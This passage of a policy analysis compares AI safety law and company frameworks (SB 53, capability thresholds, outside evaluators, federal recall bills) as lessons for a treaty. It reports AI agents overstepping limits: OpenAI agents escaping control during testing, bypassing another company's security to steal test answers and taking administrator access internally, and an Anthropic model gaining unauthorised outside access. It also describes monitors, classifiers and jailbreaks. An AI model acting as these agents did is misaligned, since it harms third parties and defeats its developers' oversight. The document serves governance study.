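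On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, including conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information.

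OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face attack without requiring an injury, but it applies only when a third party is involved. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The definition would exclude a model taking over its own developer's computers, which may be a more alarming sign than a model stealing test answers from another company. OpenAI separately asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development, which would make such a takeover harder but would not necessarily require a developer to report it.

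OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who thinks the new rules could hold back competitors that can't easily absorb the cost. OpenAI said its own safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Treaty drafters should likewise expect the first company to meet a costly standard to want everyone else held to it.

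California acted without waiting for an amendment. Fifteen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI for answers in August. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On 16 November, Bonta sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco.

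The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and endangered the public by testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

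Boone reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory has identified. Pusateri added that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. But the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

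The penalties may be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. The court could count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, and Bonta also wants any profits from the alleged violations. But the most valuable remedy would be an order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests models.

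General law was able to reach this incident because it has no compute threshold and no closed list of incidents. That breadth also makes it uncertain, since OpenAI could not have looked up in advance whether a failed test environment counts as a public nuisance. Countries that sign a treaty would have much less to fall back on. An international court generally can't hear a case against a country that hasn't accepted its jurisdiction, so an incident that the treaty's definitions miss may have no legal consequences.

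### When the developer writes the rule

In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year by not following its own framework (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published the framework, which the law requires, in May. In it, the company promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each tier has its own safeguards. OpenAI then released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of their tiers.

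OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit the legal requirements. The Midas Project replies that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, the danger that the July attack had just made obvious.

On the reported facts, the Midas Project has the stronger argument, because OpenAI promised a tier for each category and hasn't published one. A court might still find that the company had assigned tiers privately, or that the two frameworks together satisfied the law. SB 53 lets only the Attorney General seek the penalty, so the Midas Project can't bring the case itself.

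An earlier dispute was less clear. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high hacking risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that it had meant to require those safeguards in fewer cases, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

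These disputes give developers a reason to promise less, because outsiders can catch a company violating precise tiers much more easily than general principles. The incentive to be vague is small under SB 53, where three violations cost at most $3 million. It would be far stronger under a treaty that let each developer or country write the conditions for its own certificate, because permission to build the model would depend on meeting those conditions.

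### How long it takes to create auditors

MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports that Newsom signed two laws in September 2026 on who may audit AI systems. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a register for AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and reports. Moses points out that neither law requires a developer to have an audit. A developer that chooses an audit under SB 813 gets some legal benefit, because the audit will be relevant, though not decisive, if someone later sues over harm.

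Under an earlier version of SB 813, ordinary auditors would check whether a system met California's legal requirements, according to the California State Assembly. Verification organizations would judge whether it went well beyond them. A treaty's certifier would need the second, harder skill, because it has to decide whether an unfamiliar model is safe enough to exist.

The state expects the work to take years. The Government Operations Agency must hold working groups, choose standards, write criteria and then assess applicants. The June 2026 version of SB 813, as summarised by CalMatters, gave the agency until January 2028 to take the required steps. Moses gives 1 May 2027 as the date for the designation criteria. Each organization then reports yearly, starting no sooner than 12 months after its initial designation, so one designated on 1 May 2027 would not report until May 2028.

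California's register of auditors opens in 2029, about three and a half years after the July 2025 committee hearing (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025). Illinois developers will need their first yearly audits in 2028, so they will have to choose from firms that no California official has yet checked.

These dates are a rough guide to how long a treaty would need. Frightened governments can move faster, but California has the advantage of a single legislature and many AI experts nearby. A treaty's members would also have to agree on which country's auditors to trust with their most valuable secrets. If the cap took effect before there were enough certifiers, it would be a complete ban until there were, and developers and governments would press for unqualified certifiers to fill the gap.

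### California's plan for mandatory standards

On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026). He told agencies to speed up the auditor laws and recommend further rules. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reported the results two months later.

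Under the recommendations, developers would largely stop writing their own rules. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report more kinds of incidents and prove they could shut down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.

California would also gain the power to cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This is the closest any of the three states has come to the kind of cap a treaty would impose. But it would limit a way of doing research, and a small model might do that research as well as a large one, so inspectors would need to know both what a company's computers were doing and how many operations they performed.

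None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A California bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. Moses notes that an urgency clause allows an earlier effective date but needs a two-thirds vote. Moses also expects the federal government to resist binding safety requirements.

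### Disputes with nobody to decide them early

A developer that doubts whether SB 53 covers it has no official to ask for a binding answer. A company might calculate that a model took 9.7 × 10^25 operations, leaving out a batch of synthetic data that would bring the total to 1.03 × 10^26. A provider that close to the threshold in Europe would file its estimate and could argue with the Commission. In California, the company decides it isn't covered and publishes nothing. If the Attorney General finds out and disagrees, a court may settle the question years after the model's release.

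California has no equivalent of designation either. After the Hugging Face attack, no state official could have moved the two models into a higher tier on the basis of what their agents had done. If the models were trained with less than 10^26 operations, only the legislature could have brought them under the law. The state will review its definitions every year, but any change would apply to everyone and couldn't single out one dangerous model.

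A treaty might borrow one procedure from SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services can recognise a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and breaking that rule counts as breaking California's law. Treaty members could similarly recognise each other's inspection systems, which would spare developers from reporting the same incident to dozens of governments. But while Californian officials need to judge how strict a federal rule is, treaty members would also have to judge whether another government enforces its rules against its own laboratories.

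## Developers' capability levels and if-then commitments

The largest developers mostly write their own *if-then commitments* in the safety frameworks that the three state laws require. Under such a commitment, if a model has a stated ability, stated safeguards must be in place, and the developer will wait until they are. Certification under a tiered treaty would have much the same structure, except that a developer could not rewrite the conditions.

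### An ability, a test, a safeguard and a promise to wait

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

Karnofsky's main example starts with a dangerous ability, or *tripwire*: the model can coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The paper specifies someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model crosses the tripwire if its advice gives that person a substantial chance of success, such as more than 10 percent.

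A model with this ability needs safeguards that reliably stop determined users from getting the advice out of it, and security that makes terrorists very unlikely to steal its weights. A developer that can't provide both should not release the model or even store it. Since training a model requires storing it, the developer would probably have to pause when tests first show that the tripwire is near.

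Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments could appeal to people who disagree about how soon models that need strong safeguards will arrive. Someone who expects these models next year would expect the safeguards next year too, while someone who thinks they will never arrive would be agreeing to little more than some tests.

The idea spread quickly. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds. They also agreed that the thresholds should align with relevant international agreements their home governments had joined. A treaty could therefore supply the thresholds for promises companies have already made, though nobody can enforce those promises.

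### What a test can establish

The most direct test of Karnofsky's tripwire would be to give novices a laboratory and the model, and see whether they produce the weapon. Nobody should run that test, so researchers use substitutes. They can have volunteers do similar laboratory work with a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert answer volunteers' questions by chat in place of the model, to learn which steps need the most help. The cheapest and most common method in 2024 was to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry.

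Answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work, so a model that does badly on question tests is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser. A high score doesn't show that a model could give that guidance. When models start passing all of the question tests, the developer needs a harder test to find out whether they can.

A low score also means little if the testers didn't try hard to get a high one. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, or sampling several answers and keeping the best (Anthropic, 2026).

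Developers also need a safety margin because a model can improve after testing. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold margin, so that a model cleared at one level of effective compute would still be safe at six times that level. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science could not support confident predictions of how large the margin should be.

### Three companies' thresholds

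The comparison below draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024). Google DeepMind has since revised its framework, but the original is a useful example of a looser design.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
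| Levels | A list of separate thresholds | High and Critical | Critical capability levels |
| Biology and chemistry | Lower: significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Upper: replace the rare experts needed to create novel weapons | High: help novices create known threats. Critical: help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the work without people | Significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats |
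| Hacking | None | High: automate whole operations against reasonably protected targets. Critical: find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help | Automate opportunistic attacks on weakly protected organisations, or let an amateur carry out severe attacks |
| AI research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career assistant. Critical: fully automate AI research | Significantly speed up research at a leading laboratory |
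| Safeguards | Listed for each threshold, as company plans and as stricter advice for the whole industry | High: before release. Critical: during development as well | Chosen case by case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The company |

The three companies nearly agree on biology. Each sets a threshold at helping people without expert training make weapons that already exist, so treaty negotiators would have a natural place to start. The companies agree much less on hacking and AI research. Anthropic has no hacking threshold, although one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations in 2026. It does have a threshold for models that are misaligned (have goals their developer didn't intend), that people rely on heavily, and that could sabotage important work.

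Even the biology thresholds depend on words such as "significantly". Karnofsky's 10 percent figure is more precise, but nobody could measure it without running something close to the forbidden experiment. A treaty would probably have to define the threshold by a named set of tests and accept that they will need replacing.

In August 2026, three months after publishing its separate framework for California's law, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the Preparedness Framework to unify its safeguards across training and deployment.

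### ASL-3 and the decision to act without proof

Anthropic used to group its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which it modelled on biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A model that could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons required ASL-3 safeguards.

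Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the biology threshold. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold.

The plan Anthropic had published the previous October had four layers of deployment safeguards. The first controlled who could use the model with weaker restrictions. The second used *classifiers*, smaller AI models that check each question and answer in real time and block dangerous ones. The third was a more thorough review of conversations afterwards, and the fourth was a search for new *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, so that engineers could fix them quickly. ASL-3 also required stronger security for the weights.

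Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security requirement. ASL-3 already excluded the most sophisticated insiders, employees working for a foreign state. The new version also excluded other sophisticated insiders and any employee compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a widely shared jailbreak than from theft. It added that only a few employees might be able to steal the weights.

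That argument is plausible, but the timing shows the problem with letting the same company write both the trigger and the safeguard. Anthropic could relax the safeguard just before the trigger applied. A treaty should fix the requirements for a tier before anyone applies to enter it.

The larger lesson concerns the burden of proof. A rule can require safeguards once tests show that a model is dangerous, or whenever tests fail to show that it isn't. Suppose a certifier tests 100 models, of which 10 have a dangerous ability, and gets these results:

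| Test result | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Ability shown | 5 | 2 |
| Unclear | 4 | 28 |
| Ability ruled out | 1 | 60 |

If the certifier acts only when tests show the ability, 7 models get safeguards, but 5 of the 10 dangerous models do not. If it also acts on unclear results, as Anthropic did, 39 models get safeguards, including 9 of the dangerous models and 30 harmless ones. Now suppose that models improve until the tests are too easy, and results become unclear for 50 of the 60 harmless models that the tests used to clear. Acting on unclear results would then put safeguards on 80 of the 90 harmless models.

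For Anthropic, mistaking a harmless model for a dangerous one meant running classifiers on it and guarding its weights more tightly than necessary. A precautionary cap would ban the model, so unless evaluators kept developing harder tests, the cap would eventually ban nearly every model above the threshold.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. As a precaution, it restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the weights, and paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new standard.

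According to Karnofsky, OpenAI's original 2023 framework barred further development of a model that was still Critical after safeguards. The 2025 version was vaguer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, objected that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical models. OpenAI defined many of its stronger requirements in the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and when Astra already existed.

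Those requirements are fairly demanding. Automated monitors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitors. The company also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. These measures show treaty drafters that a company can attach safeguards to training as well as to release. OpenAI later released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

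In its September system card (the report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower biology threshold, which covers known kinds of weapon. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the upper one, which covers novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that tests for these thresholds would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

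Other tests have had similar trouble. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. Conclusions like that depend on the next model continuing the trend, so they would be least reliable if a model departed from it, which is the case that worries Mowshowitz.

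### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

Anthropic's AI research threshold is the most ambitious of these triggers because it measures the pace of the company's progress as well as the ability of one model. It requires the pace to double, so that the company makes two years' normal progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold. AI doing the research must also plausibly account for a large part of the doubling, and the trend must point towards still faster progress.

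In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed its definition of the threshold. If AI tools double the pace of research but other sources of progress slow by half, overall progress stays the same and the threshold is not met. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that this has been hard to define.

Anthropic had been struggling to apply the threshold all year. In February it said that confidently ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's first risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse.

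Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than double. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR had access to the private version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

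METR also published a broader estimate that day. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold of 2 is well inside that range, so even evaluators with unusually good data could not tell whether Anthropic was above or below it.

Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, because the system card covers a single model and the filing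 covers the direction of the company's research.

Anthropic's policy deliberately allows the company to act on a forecast, because test scores show an acceleration only after the research that caused it is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had failed to notice one acceleration until afterwards. A treaty would need a similar provision for the same reason. But Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and a government could hardly accept a ban, or an exemption from one, on that basis.

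Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop, though under the policy it had until February, it might have had to pause. The company plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including threats from its own staff and models. It also plans ambitious security projects, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports with at least one outside reviewer.

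### How competition weakened the promises

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The policy that replaced it on 24 February 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

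Anthropic's reason is that society faces the combined risk from all developers. If a careful developer pauses and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. The careful developer also loses influence and the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic accepted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still makes two conditional promises about models that meet the AI research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers the most dangerous case, a close race in which some competitors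 have weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances but does not promise to.

Critics see the removal of the pause promise as a serious failure. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February change. A promise to pause matters most when competitors won't pause, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. The timing looks bad too, because two weeks before the change Anthropic had said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the AI research threshold.

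Anthropic is probably right that one company's pause would achieve little if its rivals caught up and passed it. But that was equally true in 2023, when it made the promise, and outsiders who relied on the promise had no say in its removal. Karnofsky anticipated the problem in 2024 and suggested an "escape clause" that releases a developer if a rival without such commitments is close to building a better model. With such a clause, everyone would at least know in advance when the promise ends.

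OpenAI also made its commitments depend on what its competitors release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

Companies can still slow down without a binding promise, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. OpenAI paused some training in August. In November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive also announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first, but wants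 laws that would slow frontier development. These pauses were useful, but each company decided when to start its own pause and what would end it.

A treaty would largely remove Anthropic's reason for dropping its commitment, because the same rule would bind the other developers. Anthropic thinks third parties should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence, which is close to asking for an international certifier.

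Anthropic also expects a credible regime to make security easier. For its most demanding thresholds, it recommends security at roughly the fourth level of a scale from the research organisation RAND, which is strong enough to resist very capable attackers. But developers and governments bound by the same credible rules would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. One major country outside the treaty would bring back the need for strong security and the temptation to use an escape clause.

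### Evaluators with a desk in the building

An outside evaluator could make it harder for a company to misjudge its own thresholds. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope.

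METR's work on Anthropic shows how much the terms changed within a few months.

| METR's publication | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September: tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit |
| 20 October: review of misalignment risks | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could redact or veto; did neither |
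| 5 November: assessment of AI research | Extensive internal data, including forecasts, and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

The first row comes from METR (2026), which did that work without pay. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the second row's terms, which predated the new arrangement, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept their conclusions.

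The better access seems to have mattered. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Data on unreleased models made that explanation untenable. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. A treaty body that saw only released models could easily mistake an acceleration for a one-time jump.

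But readers can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may well be true, since evidence of how quickly a company is improving is likely to reveal how. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, which is much better than leaving the gaps undisclosed.

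OpenAI's evaluators also publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a lot if the evaluators were warning about a model due for release the following week.

Anthropic's policy sets sensible standards for its outside reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their success should not depend entirely on working for companies like it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission, must approve the choice. Still, Anthropic proposes the candidates, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually make the final decision about a model. The board and the trust must also approve the risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

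The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. An examiner reports to a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR can only publish a report. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, which would at least prevent a company from removing them. For a treaty, the evaluators would also need to show the certifier the evidence that they can't publish. Anthropic would presumably object to sharing it with a body that included its competitors' governments, but those governments wouldn't want to certify a model without seeing it.

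## Rules that let a government stop a model

Unlike METR, which can publish a warning about a dangerous model, a government can order the developer to withdraw it. The US government did so in June 2026, ten days after the president signed an order that disclaimed any compulsory licensing. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare that October, Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system. No federal statute requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, but the largest developers now have good reason to ask for it. Members of Congress have since proposed several ways to put the power to stop a model into law, and one bill comes close to a cap that officials lift model by model.

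### From a voluntary framework to a recall

In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had set 90 days, according to a commentator quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the order's statement that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The president could not have created such a requirement alone. It would have needed an existing or new statute, and the order relied on neither, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

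The Commerce Department soon turned to an existing statute on export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. On 12 June it applied these controls to Claude Mythos 5 and to Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable. Americans lost access too, presumably because a company that sells over the internet can't easily tell which of its users are foreign. Both models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

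According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a report from Amazon about a jailbreak apparently triggered the government's action. The government had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic therefore had no public standard to meet to get the models back.

Anthropic's legal options were poor. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes most of the Commerce Department's export controls, exempts those controls from the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, but a ruling could easily take longer than 19 days.

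OpenAI got milder treatment two weeks later. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. After OpenAI showed the government what the models could do, officials asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, and it agreed. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI could have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Because the government had not issued an order, OpenAI had nothing to appeal.

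The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner listed what outsiders did not know: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters most for a treaty, because an international certifier can't test an American model if US rules deny foreigners access to it.

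Axios reports in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework also leaves out open-weight models. One consultant told the outlet that it was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. This limit is natural for a voluntary arrangement with American companies, but it exempts the models that no government can recall. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a developer has published weights, export controls work only at certain chokepoints. A treaty would therefore have to require approval before publication.

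Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### The proposals in Congress

Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that were before Congress or in draft in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Anthropic's draft, which Politico obtained in October, would give the government a much narrower power.

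| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Anthropic |
| Approval needed before release? | No | Yes | No, but the government tests the model first | No |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent evaluators who register with the Commerce Department |
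| What decides the outcome | Whether the government finds the model dangerous; no binding federal safety standards | Whether the developer gets approval | Whether the model meets government standards and the Commerce Secretary finds the danger acceptable | Whether the government can show an imminent risk of a defined catastrophe |

The original FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Lori Trahan introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes further tiers for larger developers, one based on $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending. A blocking power limited to models above 10^26 operations would miss any dangerous model trained with less. The July bill let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development as well as its deployment,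 as the Foundation for American Innovation notes. The power over development matters for a cap because a power over release alone would not stop a developer from building a dangerous model and using it internally.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Of the four, it most resembles a treaty's certificate, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Even that would be an improvement, because developers could read the rules in a statute.

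The SAFE AI Act draft, released a day earlier, falls between licensing and free release. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and before release. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, which could include compute. This power is the closest thing to a cap in the federal proposals, but it would limit only how fast a company's models improve, so they could still reach any level of capability given enough time.

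The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this as a power for "serious and immediate danger". Most other measures would start after 18 months. By then, if training methods kept becoming three times more efficient each year, developers would need only about a fifth of the compute to train a model with the same ability.

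Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government would have to show this to a court. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, and evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

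Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that this would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The June recall supports the objection, because a report of one jailbreak would probably not have convinced a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. Under this test, Fable would likely have stayed on sale. That would be a flaw if the recall was justified, but nobody outside the government has been able to judge whether it was.

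Other proposals would let the government stop a model without creating much of a licensing system. A House "kill switch" bill, unveiled two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators were considering letting the government block unsafe models and imposing a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

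### One uncertain model under two rules

In the earlier example, a certifier tested 100 models and got unclear results for 32, of which 4 were dangerous and 28 were harmless. If a developer's new model is one of the 32, the chance that it is dangerous is one in eight.

The same test results can block a model or allow its release, depending on who has the burden of proof. If the results are unclear and leave a one-in-eight chance that the model is dangerous, a developer that needs permission and must show the model is safe has to wait. If the government must instead prove the model dangerous to stop it, the developer can release it, because one in eight is well short of "more likely than not", the usual standard in American civil cases.

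| Test result | Models | Developer must show safety | Government must prove danger |
|---|---|---|---|
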